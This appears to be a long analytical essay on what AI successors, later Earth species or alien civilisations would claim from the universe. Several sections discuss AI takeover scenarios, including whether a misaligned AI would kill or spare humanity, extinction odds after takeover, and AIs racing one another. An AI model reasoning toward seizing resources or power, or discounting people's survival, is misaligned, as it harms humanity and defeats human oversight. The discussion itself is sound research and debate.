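V = 1 − e^(−R)

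so that V approaches 1 but never passes it. With ten stars it already has 99.995 percent of everything it could want, and the rest of the reachable universe can add only the last 0.005 percent. To the successor that computes pi, 10²¹ stars might be worth 10²⁰ times as much as ten.

The first successor would also choose ten stars for certain over an even chance of getting everything or nothing, while the second would gamble. Satiable successors like the first should therefore find it much easier to divide the universe peacefully.

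A successor with a satiable goal may still expand. It may be worth pursuing the last 0.005 percent if sending probes takes almost nothing away from the goal, much as Bostrom's paperclip-maker keeps rechecking its count. Fear of neighbours is a stronger motive for expanding. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that civilisations content with local resources might be common, but warn that not expanding is risky if expansive civilisations exist. The book-keeper might claim distant stars only to stop someone else from using them to attack its library.

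### Why one expanding lineage is enough

Even if almost every successor were content with a few stars, the exceptions could fill the rest of the universe. Hanson (2003) made this argument on a mailing list, in reply to Robert Bradbury, who believed that advanced life would choose to stay small and hidden. Hanson argued that selection doesn't need biology, because uploads would also copy themselves and pass on differences in behaviour. A single power could control who reproduces on Earth, but it might eventually have to compete with powers elsewhere. Hanson thinks only unified control of the universe could end selection in the long run.

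Voluntary restraint is fragile when it depends on many groups. If each of 1,000 independent groups had a 99 percent chance of never launching an expanding lineage, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. The groups might not be independent, since societies that think carefully could all reach the same conclusion. But restraint would last only if every later copy and dissident faction also kept to it.

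Restraint could also be universal if nobody could travel between the stars, but the studies of probes described earlier give little reason to expect that. If such travel is possible, someone would have to enforce restraint. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states could contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. To do this everywhere, they would have to spread through space themselves and keep watchers near every star from which an expansion might begin, even if they used very little of what they guarded. If no other civilisation were within reach, a successor from Earth would only have to control launches from its own solar system.

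### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

Nobody has observed enough technological societies to know how often they stop growing. Haqq-Misra and colleagues instead tried to map which futures are possible, and reached the ten scenarios mentioned in the opening section by elimination. They paired 16 combinations of economic, political and social systems with 360 combinations of technology, which gave 5,760 possible futures. They then scored pairs of features for consistency and discarded futures whose features clashed, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. The AI model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers made the final decisions.

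Three social systems and 11 technological ones remained. The researchers judged 16 of the 33 possible combinations compatible, then merged similar ones to get ten scenarios. Claude drafted a description of each world, and the researchers added details such as populations and land use. Energy use is stable in five scenarios, still growing in four, and repeatedly rising and collapsing in one.

The fastest growth occurs in "Deus Ex Machina", the only scenario in which a non-biological civilisation takes over most of the solar system. Sentient AIs leave Earth and build on and around the other planets. People stay behind with technology that makes necessities plentiful, so the scenario would count as replacement without extinction. After a thousand years the solar system has 200 trillion inhabitants, who use about a billionth of the Sun's output. In a follow-up paper, Haqq-Misra and colleagues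 use cases like this to argue that energy use and expansion through space needn't rise together.

The scenario's growth rate of 0.98 percent a year follows from its assumptions. The researchers chose the population, gave every inhabitant 75 gigajoules of energy a year, enough for a good human life today, and calculated the growth needed to reach that total from present energy use. An AI might need far more or far less energy than a person. If each inhabitant used 100 times as much, the rate would be about 1.4 percent. The scenario also includes faster-than-light travel, which nobody knows how to achieve.

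The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so five stable ones out of ten doesn't mean a 50 percent chance of stability. The count depends on which features the researchers listed and which results they merged. For example, one of the stable scenarios, "Out of Eden", represents four of the original 16 combinations. All ten also start from today's Earth, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn in a later paper that technology elsewhere might have little in common with ours.

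Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in another paper in the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series, simulated how the same ten civilisations might collapse and recover. On average, the AI civilisation first collapsed around year 689. It started with 900 units of resources and used 1.3 a year, so by simple division its stock would last about 692 years. The researchers chose the starting stock and the rate of use to fit the story, and in the model the AIs could not add to their stock by settling new places.

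## What successors would leave for Earth, other life and surviving people

A successor that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap so that Earth stayed lit. At a distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An expanding successor would therefore lose very little by sparing Earth.

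Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a successor wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because that light is a tiny share of the Sun's output. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, yet Arnault won't send $77 to anyone who asks. A successor that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else, so it would leave one only if it wanted something on Earth to have light. A successor that gave away energy at random would be unlikely to choose Earth. If Arnault gave away his fortune in random gifts of $77, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that he could pay for.

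Trade might not save Earth, because a stronger party can take land instead of trading for it. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently, but the law assumes that each side keeps its own land and workers.

This argument defeats the claim that the solar system's size alone would protect people, but it doesn't show that a successor would be indifferent to them. As MIRI notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so a successor that wanted to keep everyone alive could power their bodies with 800 billion watts, about 1/220,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

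### Time costs more than sunlight

For a successor that wants to settle other galaxies, the main disadvantage of sparing Earth is delay. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that about three become unreachable each year.

| What the successor gives up | Amount lost | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| The light that falls on Earth | Less than a billionth of one star's output | Less than 10⁻³⁰ |
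| The whole Sun | One star | At most 10⁻²¹ |
| A month before departure | A quarter of a galaxy | 1 part in 80 billion |
| A year before departure | Three galaxies | 1 part in 7 billion |
| Three years before departure | Nine galaxies | 1 part in 2 billion |

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would need this time mostly to build shelters and move people into them. A month's delay would lose it more than ten billion stars, far more than the one star it would lose by letting people keep the Sun for good. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping only uploads might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources.

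Preserving Earth would require a bigger sacrifice, because the expansion starts here. At the rates given in the last section, waste heat would warm the planet by 6 °C after about nine doublings of today's energy use, long before the 44 or so needed to match the Sun's output. A successor that wanted to protect the climate would have to move its growth into space while its industry was still small. Greenblatt thinks moving early would delay the successor by less than three years, and probably less than one. But a successor could also keep people alive in shelters while boiling the oceans.

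A gap in the collectors also wouldn't help Earth if the successor wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that a machine's energy, most of which is locked up in its mass, ultimately limits how much computing it can do. Sparing the Sun would be a negligible loss to a successor that could wait to reach other stars, but one that couldn't wait would give up nearly all the mass and energy available to it.

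### Whether slight caring would buy a slight share

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them, because it would use the biosphere's energy and the Sun's and would have reason to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Paul Christiano replied that the AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing people, so even a tiny preference for their survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on strangers they barely care about. Another commenter added that a successor could assign several AI guards to every person to keep people from building a rival.

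A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something doesn't lead to giving it a small share of resources. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

The objection depends on whether the successor places a fixed value on people or devotes a fraction of its resources to them. Suppose sheltering everyone would delay its departure by a month, and that it would lose a quarter of a galaxy by waiting. If human survival is worth a hundredth of a galaxy to it, it won't wait, however much it has. If it devotes a billionth of its resources to people, it can give up 20 galaxies for them, which allows a delay of more than six years. A trillionth would allow about two and a half days. With that little time it might save only uploads, but a billionth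 could save both people and their planet.

Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up such a fraction. He finds this kind of caring natural because people have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI caring only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. The restraint he describes requires a successor to respect those who already exist, which is different from liking the sight of people a little.

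Soares replied that any weak preferences a successor had about humans would probably be distorted, and that something other than existing people would probably satisfy them best. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he said he might spend $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. A successor that was slightly fond of people might likewise turn them into something it liked better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the related point that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time needn't be 95 percent nice.

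Christiano thinks most people who want to help a weaker species would ask it first and try something else if it objected. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a successor to alter people instead of killing them. He and Greenblatt agree that, at best, people would have little say in the future.

### Rough odds of survival

Greenblatt also gives estimates for a scenario in which AIs with aims their developers never intended seize nearly all power. He gives about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these imply about a 70 percent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

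An AI with a minor goal of sparing humanity could still fail to do so if it was impatient or never got round to it. It could also fail because it was racing other AIs, since even a short delay can let a rival take everything, as in the race to claim space. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent. Industrial expansion accounts for most of that risk, and the rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die when outcomes short of extinction are included.

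These guesses depend heavily on the 85 percent figure. One commenter put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If the figure is 12 percent instead of 85, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls from about 70 percent to 10. Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60 percent of his confidence in such a motive to trade, for example aliens compensating an AI for keeping people alive, and 40 percent to the AI's own kindness.

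### Living on an allotment

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely outcome in which people survive and live well but never control more than a tiny fraction of the universe. It argues that successors would have no reason to treat people as people treat farm animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farms extract something valuable from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people. It would also have the skill to give them a good home, so the only significant resources it would have to give up are matter and energy.

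Even a tiny share of the successor's resources could be enormous by present standards. If 8 billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would have about 2,500 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, they would be relatively but not absolutely disempowered. They still couldn't grow into minds as powerful as the successor's, because that would take more matter than they had. In the very distant future, their supplies would also run out before the successor's.

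All of this requires a successor that cares at least a little. The essay compares the care needed to that of people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and wouldn't let it die out if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. It suggests that training on human text might produce that much care.

Readers doubted this, partly because people who learned from the same culture have often treated indigenous peoples and other species badly. One noted that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the sea floor, which shows that the very rich do spend money on odd causes but that the beneficiaries don't choose them. The essay's own defence also allows for a stingy successor that could let everyone alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

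### Wild nature

The regrowth of forests over cities, a thought that comforts many people who imagine human extinction, is more plausible after a pandemic or nuclear war than after machines replace humanity. A pandemic or war would leave sunlight and soil for whatever survived, whereas machines would still be using the same sunlight and atoms.

Living things occupy a thin layer on top of useful material. About 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface, and Earth makes up roughly half the mass of the four rocky planets. A successor that needed iron and silicon quickly would have few substitutes for Earth nearby. If it captured the Sun's whole output, it could in principle collect enough energy in about a week to pull the planet apart against its own gravity.

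Earth's organisms would be worth little to successors as a resource. Soares roughly recalls that burning everything alive on a patch of ground would release about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight falling there. Heat, darkness and mining are greater dangers to wild nature than demand for biomass. Christiano likewise thinks the side effects of rapid industrial growth matter much more than a shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

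A middle possibility is that a partly misaligned AI would keep one planet as a nature reserve, because many people value conservation, it may be a fairly simple aim for an AI to pick up, and one planet is a tiny part of what a successor could own. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* objects that the wish to preserve nature looks like an accident of human psychology that an AI might well lack.

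An AI that wanted to preserve wild nature would probably spare people too, since sparing them would take few extra resources. The most likely exception is an AI that killed people because it feared they might build a rival superintelligence, which forests can't do. People could also survive without wild nature, in shelters on a ruined planet. A successor that kept a nature reserve might still redesign it to suit its own taste. Soares suspects that human conservationists with enough power would also redesign nature, either to end animal suffering or to suit their taste.

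### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, argued that successors would protect living things out of self-interest. The hypothesis holds that living things help keep the Earth's surface fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted the rise of electronic beings that would design themselves and think about 10,000 times faster than people. The Sun grows brighter with age, and Lovelock believed that an overheated Earth would be as deadly to these beings as to organic life. Plants and other organisms cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the new beings would want to keep them. He expected these beings to regard people roughly as people regard plants.

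This kind of self-interest could motivate a completely indifferent successor, but only while it lived on Earth and had no better way to cool it. The sunshade mentioned earlier would cool the planet without plants. The brightening Sun is also a much slower threat than the machines' own waste heat. The Sun takes roughly 100 million years to brighten by 1 percent, whereas energy use growing by 2 percent a year from today's level would add as much heat in about two centuries. Forests could offset only a little of that heat. Machines that moved into space to escape it would no longer need a cool Earth.

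### Letters to a successor

Some writers have tried to persuade successors directly. *Epistle to the Successor*, by Chakrabarti (2025), is an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity and the ecosystems it depends on. It revises a 2023 letter by the economist James Miller and colleagues, and Chakrabarti hopes it will end up in training data. An earlier work, *Message to Any Future AI*, tries to convince even a paperclip-making AI that sparing people is in its interest. The *Epistle* asks for survival rather than power, so a successor could grant the request and still control the rest of the reachable universe.

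Chakrabarti accepts that a superintelligence would already know these arguments and might be able to refute them. The arguments would persuade an indifferent successor only under certain conditions.

| Reason for sparing people | What an indifferent successor would also have to believe |
|---|---|
| They may prove useful later | Archives and stored DNA wouldn't be enough |
| The successor may be in a simulation that tests it | Testers who reward mercy are likelier than testers who punish it |
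| Aliens may judge it by how it treated people | It will meet aliens who can check and who care |
| Its own creations may follow its example | It can't control them more reliably by design |
| It may discover a universal morality | It would want to obey that morality |

The first reason is a stronger argument for keeping information than for keeping people. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a hostile reply to the 2023 letter, objects that the letter gives no figures showing that recreating humanity would take more resources than preserving it. It adds that some of the letter's reasons would justify keeping only a few people.

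The possibility that a successor is being tested in a simulation is a stronger reason for it to spare people, because doing so takes so little. If it saw even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything for harming people, it should accept a year's delay, which would lose it only one part in 7 billion of what it could otherwise have. But it could just as easily imagine testers who want it to expand without hesitation. The argument works only if sparing people is still the better choice after weighing both kinds of testers, and only if the successor cares what happens outside the simulation.

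A successor might spare humans in case aliens would reward it, but this raises a similar problem. A critic of Greenblatt's post pointed out that the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. Even then, the successor might satisfy them with stored copies of people.

Setting an example for later AIs is an even weaker reason for a successor to be kind to humans. The *Epistle* warns that a successor's distant creations might drift from its goals and become dangerous to it. But if those creations didn't already care about their makers, it is unclear why the successor's kindness to humans would restrain them.

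### Making people part of an AI's self-interest

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from what an AI has reason to regard as itself. Copies and later versions of an AI can share most of its memories and character, so Hendrycks treats identity as a matter of degree. An AI with the identity pattern u would try to maximise

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each person, animal or AI i, and c(i), its connectedness, is the share of the pattern that it carries. If several of them carry the same piece of information, they divide the credit for it equally. An AI that shared years of private history with someone would count part of that person's wellbeing as its own. Hendrycks therefore recommends personal AIs over a single model that serves everyone, and treats privacy as a safety measure. If a million other AIs held the same memories, each carrier's credit for them would shrink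 to almost nothing.

A simple case exposes a difficulty with dividing the credit. Suppose 2 percent of an AI's pattern consists of memories that it shares with one person, and the AI alone holds the rest. They divide the 2 percent equally, so the AI's total is

S = 0.99 × w(AI) + 0.01 × w(person)

If the person dies and the AI keeps the memories, it is their only carrier and the total becomes w(AI). By this formula, the AI gains from the death whenever its wellbeing is higher than the person's. Hendrycks could reply that the person would have kept creating new shared history, and might have preserved part of the pattern if the AI's hardware failed. He also says better measures of connectedness may exist. If carriers didn't divide the credit, the death would be a loss to the AI.

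The theory is mainly a plan for building AIs that care about wellbeing. It gives an indifferent AI, such as one that wants only to compute more digits of pi, little reason to start caring about a sum of wellbeing. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will tend to care about connected wellbeing anyway, but the evidence he cites comes from current models.

Two of his other arguments could give even a selfish AI a reason to treat humans well. The first concerns reputation. An AI that discards weaker partners shows other AIs that it might discard them too. The second concerns AIs that expect to become obsolete. Later generations may decide which old minds to keep running or restore, and they could refuse to do so for those that destroyed their own predecessors. Both arguments assume a society of AIs that depend on one another and see the treatment of humans as relevant to the treatment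 of AIs. AIs might instead protect one another and exclude people, as they might with property rights. Neither argument would apply to a singleton that expected never to be replaced.

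## A later species on Earth, or civilisations from elsewhere

If humanity died out before building machines that could maintain themselves, it would have no successor at first. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect other life to survive human extinction unless the cause is a cosmic catastrophe, certain kinds of nanotechnology or a misaligned AI. A surviving species might eventually develop technology, or a civilisation might arrive from another star.

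Evolution would have about 1 billion years to produce another technological species before the brightening Sun makes Earth unfit for complex life, according to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear the first time, but a later species wouldn't have to start from bacteria.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the ageing of a star, so the two timescales could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million. If evolution usually produced intelligence quickly, humans would probably have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets with life would then never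 produce observers, and the exceptions would tend to produce them late.

He attributed the delay to a few hard steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a planet stays habitable for T years, and life must pass n hard steps in order, with average waits of a₁, a₂ and so on, all much longer than T. The chance of completing them in time is about

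P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

If T is 5 billion years and two steps take 50 billion and 500 billion years on average, about one planet in 2,000 completes both within T. Doubling T would quadruple the chance.

On the planets that succeed, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. In this example, the first step happens after an average of about 1.7 billion years and the second after 3.3 billion, although the second is ten times harder. A hard step is about equally likely to happen in any million years of the window, so on the planets that succeed, every pair of dates in the right order is about equally likely. The average gap, including the time left at the end, is T/(n + 1), where T is the length of the window and n is the number of hard steps.

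Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use this rule to estimate how many hard steps Earth has passed. They assume a window of 5.4 billion years with 1.1 billion left, which implies 3.9 steps. The gap of about 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing implies 12.5. They settle on at least six as a middle estimate. The wide range suggests that a single planet's history doesn't determine the number very precisely.

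### An estimate of how rare intelligence is

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each usually takes. The fullest version of their model has four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They first assumed only that the average wait for each step could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with equal weight on every factor of ten. They then updated these assumptions using dates from the fossil record, allowing for the fact that a planet where a step had failed would have no observers.

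| Chance that intelligence evolves in time on an Earth-like planet | Probability before using the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

There are roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so this result makes it likely that humanity is alone in it.

How extreme the result is depends heavily on the longest average wait the researchers allow in their starting assumptions. The dates are evidence against very short waits, but they fit an average wait of a trillion years as well as one of a billion trillion, because a planet with observers would look the same either way. To leave even a 10 percent probability that an Earth-like planet has better than a one in ten chance of producing intelligence, the researchers would have had to rule out in advance average waits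 above about 16 billion years. They consider that unreasonable because nobody understands how life began. Finding a second, independent origin of life would change the result much more than finding older fossils.

### The case against hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans arrived late because Earth became habitable for them late in its history. This gives a geological reason for the delay, where Carter could think of none. Earth's air held almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history, and has reliably held enough for people only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of that history. Open fires need more oxygen than people do, at least 88 percent of today's level.

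Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. They have since found amoebae whose ancestors did much the same thing separately, around 100 million years ago, but know of only three such species. If these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised them as a second case. Other steps may look unique because the first lineage to take them prevented others from doing the same.

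Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it wasn't, intelligent life would still be improbable, but for geological rather than biological reasons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for land vertebrates. This made faster evolution more plausible, but still left over 60 percent of the probability on odds worse than one in a trillion. Telescopes may help settle the question, since Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on older Earth-like planets if they are right.

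### How likely another technological species is

Intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be likely to evolve again on Earth. Complex cells and animals already exist here, so if those were the hard steps, they are done. Only the last stretch would have to be repeated. If the average wait for it is a, and Earth stays habitable for another R years, the chance of a later technological species is

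P = 1 − e^(−R/a)

| Average wait for another technological species | Chance within 1 billion years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% |
| 400 million years | 92% |
| 1 billion years | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 10% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% |

Vertebrates have lived on land for about 340 million years and have produced one known technological species. Carter's point applies here too, because people would find exactly one success in their past even if the average wait were a trillion years. The record therefore doesn't show that the average wait is a few hundred million years.

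Other animals provide evidence without this bias. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people was probably a tiny worm. Mills and colleagues report that nearly every ability behind human technology exists in some form in another lineage. They also suggest that humans may have blocked other species by taking over the niche for intelligent animals and driving out rivals such as the Neanderthals. Human extinction would reopen that niche. Still, many animals have had some of these abilities for tens of millions of years without building anything like an industry, so the final steps towards industry could be the difficult ones.

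MacAskill, quoted in Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), has said that one could reasonably put the chance of another technological species emerging at 90 percent. That corresponds to an average wait of about 430 million years. One could defend a far lower probability using Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' assumptions, and little in the fossil record would settle the disagreement.

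### What a later species would find

Human ruins would be useful only to successors that came soon. Without upkeep, much of the metal people have refined could corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. A new intelligent species would probably need millions of years to evolve. By then, according to Mills and colleagues, the traces of an industrial civilisation might be missing or hard to tell from natural deposits.

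Coal forms very slowly. Known reserves amount to roughly a trillion tonnes, most of it formed over the past 360 million years. At that average rate, 10 million years would add about three years' supply for people today, who burn about 9 billion tonnes a year, and 100 million years would add about thirty. If people died out this century, they would leave most of the coal in the ground, though they have already taken much of what was easiest to reach. If they burned nearly all of it first, a later species might have to industrialise with charcoal, wind and water power.

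Ores would recover better. Erosion lowers the continents by tens of metres per million years on average, and by much more in mountains. In 30 million years it could strip away about a kilometre of rock, along with most of today's mines, and expose deposits now too deep to work. Phosphorus that farming has washed into the sea would return when movements of the crust lifted the seabed above water. No new uranium forms, but about nine-tenths of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, would remain after 100 million years.

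The worst time for a later species to evolve would be after humanity's metal had rusted but before erosion had uncovered new ore. Descendants of surviving apes might appear then, since they would need the least further evolution. Scarcity might not stop them, but it could lengthen the time between becoming able to destroy themselves and settling other worlds. If this period lasts 120 years and the risk of collapse is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through it is 89 percent. That chance would fall to 62 percent if scarcity made the period four times as long, and to 15 percent if it made it sixteen times as long. This assumes that scarcity delays the development of spacecraft more than that of weapons.

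Whether a later species evolves at all matters far more than how late it arrives, because a delay would only slightly reduce how much of the universe it could reach. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year, a delay of 100 million years would put only about 1.5 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range.

### Grabby aliens

Civilisations from elsewhere might fill the space that life from Earth leaves empty. Hanson and colleagues divide civilisations into quiet ones and loud or "grabby" ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. In their three-parameter model, no independent civilisation like humanity can arise inside those regions.

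| Parameter | What it describes | How the researchers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | How often grabby civilisations appear | By treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for one |
| Power n | How steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time | From the number of hard steps: about 6, with a range of 3 to 12 |
| Speed | How fast they expand | From the fact that astronomers see none |

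Humanity's date can serve as a sample even if people never expand, provided they had some chance of doing so.

The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away would be visible for only 110 million years before it arrived if it spread at 90 percent of light speed, but for 9 billion years if it spread at 10 percent. An empty sky therefore suggests either that there are no grabby aliens or that they move very fast.

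The reason to believe in grabby aliens, civilisations that expand to fill the universe, is that humans seem to have come early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of 2,000. If intelligence takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet with ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it, so nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Grabby aliens would explain why humanity arose so early, because if they will fill the universe fairly soon, any civilisation that finds it empty must arise before then.

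Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from similar arithmetic but predict that planets around small red stars are more than 10,000 times as hostile to complex life as Earth. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life everywhere must follow something like Earth's path, whereas ocean worlds, for example, would escape many of the hazards. The puzzle also weakens if Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps. The case for grabby aliens rests on one surprising fact that has at least two other explanations.

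If the model is right, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within Earth's reach, so even the largest of these territories would be less than 0.2 percent of what a civilisation from Earth could have with no rivals. An expanding humanity would meet its neighbours in 200 million to 2 billion years. If Earth sent out nothing, those neighbours would take at least about twice as long to get here. They might still arrive before a later species emerged on Earth.

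*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that an expanding civilisation would be visible. Machines that spread without harvesting the light of whole galaxies would be hard to detect, so seeing no sign of expansion would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Some space that people think is unclaimed might then already have an owner.

### How much others would recover

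Riché separates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis holds that other space-faring civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources that a civilisation from Earth would have claimed. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis holds that they would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as one from Earth would.

For the saturation hypothesis, Riché estimates that others would recover at least 84 percent. He derived the figure by measuring areas in pixels on a graph from Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations, in which civilisations appear after a series of steps and expand greedily. Finnveden's more conservative 2019 model gives 64 percent.

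Both numbers depend on evidential decision theory, the view that people should judge an action by everything it would be evidence of, including things it doesn't cause. In a universe large enough to contain exact copies of humanity, a decision made here is evidence that every copy decides the same way, so the results of all those decisions count.

| What counts | Recovered, using Finnveden's model | Recovered, using Cook's model |
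|---|---|---|
| Only what humanity itself causes | Probably under 1% | Probably under 50% |
| What exact copies do as well | 64% | 84% |

An invented example shows why the copies matter so much. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be sparse or crowded. If it is sparse, there is one space-faring civilisation for every ten regions the size of the reachable universe, so humanity would get its whole region and nobody would replace it if it died out. If it is crowded, each region has ten civilisations, so humanity would get a tenth of its region, and others would take all of that tenth if humanity died out. Counting only its own effects, humanity can expect an average of 0.55 of a region (half of 1 plus half of 0.1). Others would recover an average of 0.05 of a region, which is 9 percent of humanity's expected share. But the crowded universe contains 100 times as many copies of humanity.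 Counting their effects too gives the crowded case 100 times as much weight, which raises the recovered share to 91 percent.

So a reader who rejects evidential decision theory, or doubts that exact copies exist, has little reason to accept the 84 percent figure. Weighting universes by the number of copies in them also resembles the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this assumption could greatly undermine their result, but they object that it also supports any bizarre theory with a large enough population, such as one that gives every planet an absurd number of duplicates on other planes.

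Riché concedes that stars would burn out in the time it took another civilisation to arrive, and guesses that this lowers the figure to about 79 percent. Other considerations raise it. For example, the estimate leaves out a later species on Earth, which could recover resources under any decision theory, even if no aliens are within reach. In a reply that Riché quotes, Ord thinks it more likely than not that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect, in which case recovery would depend entirely on what evolved next on Earth.

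### Whether they would use it as well

Riché suggests expecting other civilisations to do about as well as humanity by default, unless there are specific reasons to think humanity is unusual. People have seen only one technological species, and they can barely predict what it will do with a galaxy. Civilisations might also resemble one another because similar pressures shaped them. A species needs cooperation to build rockets, and selection for expansion, discussed earlier, would act on all of them.

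Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree. They expect the future people would prefer after long reflection to depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so a civilisation descended from humans would probably share more of those preferences than one descended from another animal or from aliens. Some people who read the draft objected that their own considered values were not specifically human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident that a future based on human values would be better than one controlled by a misaligned AI, according to nearly all moral views. They argue that such an AI would probably settle space and might create many digital minds as tools without caring how they felt.

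The essayist Brian Tomasik, whom Riché also quotes, thinks that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than humans, and chimpanzees or killer whales a less compassionate one. He expects a randomly chosen replacement species to be somewhat worse than humans, because humans value compassion and another species would probably value something else more. Anthony DiGiovanni points to factory farming and genocide as evidence against this view.

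Researchers could try to model how civilisations form, using evolutionary biology and economic history, to find out whether humanity is unusual. The biology looks more promising, since many traits have evolved independently several times. Historians have far fewer independent cases to compare, and still disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened.

### What extinction would lose

The two hypotheses fit into one formula. Let R be the resources that a civilisation descended from humanity would claim, h the net value it would create per unit, s the share of those resources that others would recover, and o the net value they would create per unit. The loss from human extinction is then

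Loss = R × (h − s × o)

With R at 100 and h at 1, the loss would be 100 if nobody came afterwards.

| Share recovered (s) | Value per unit created by others (o) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 100 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 58 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.84 | −0.5 | 142 |
| 0.84 | 1.5 | −26 |

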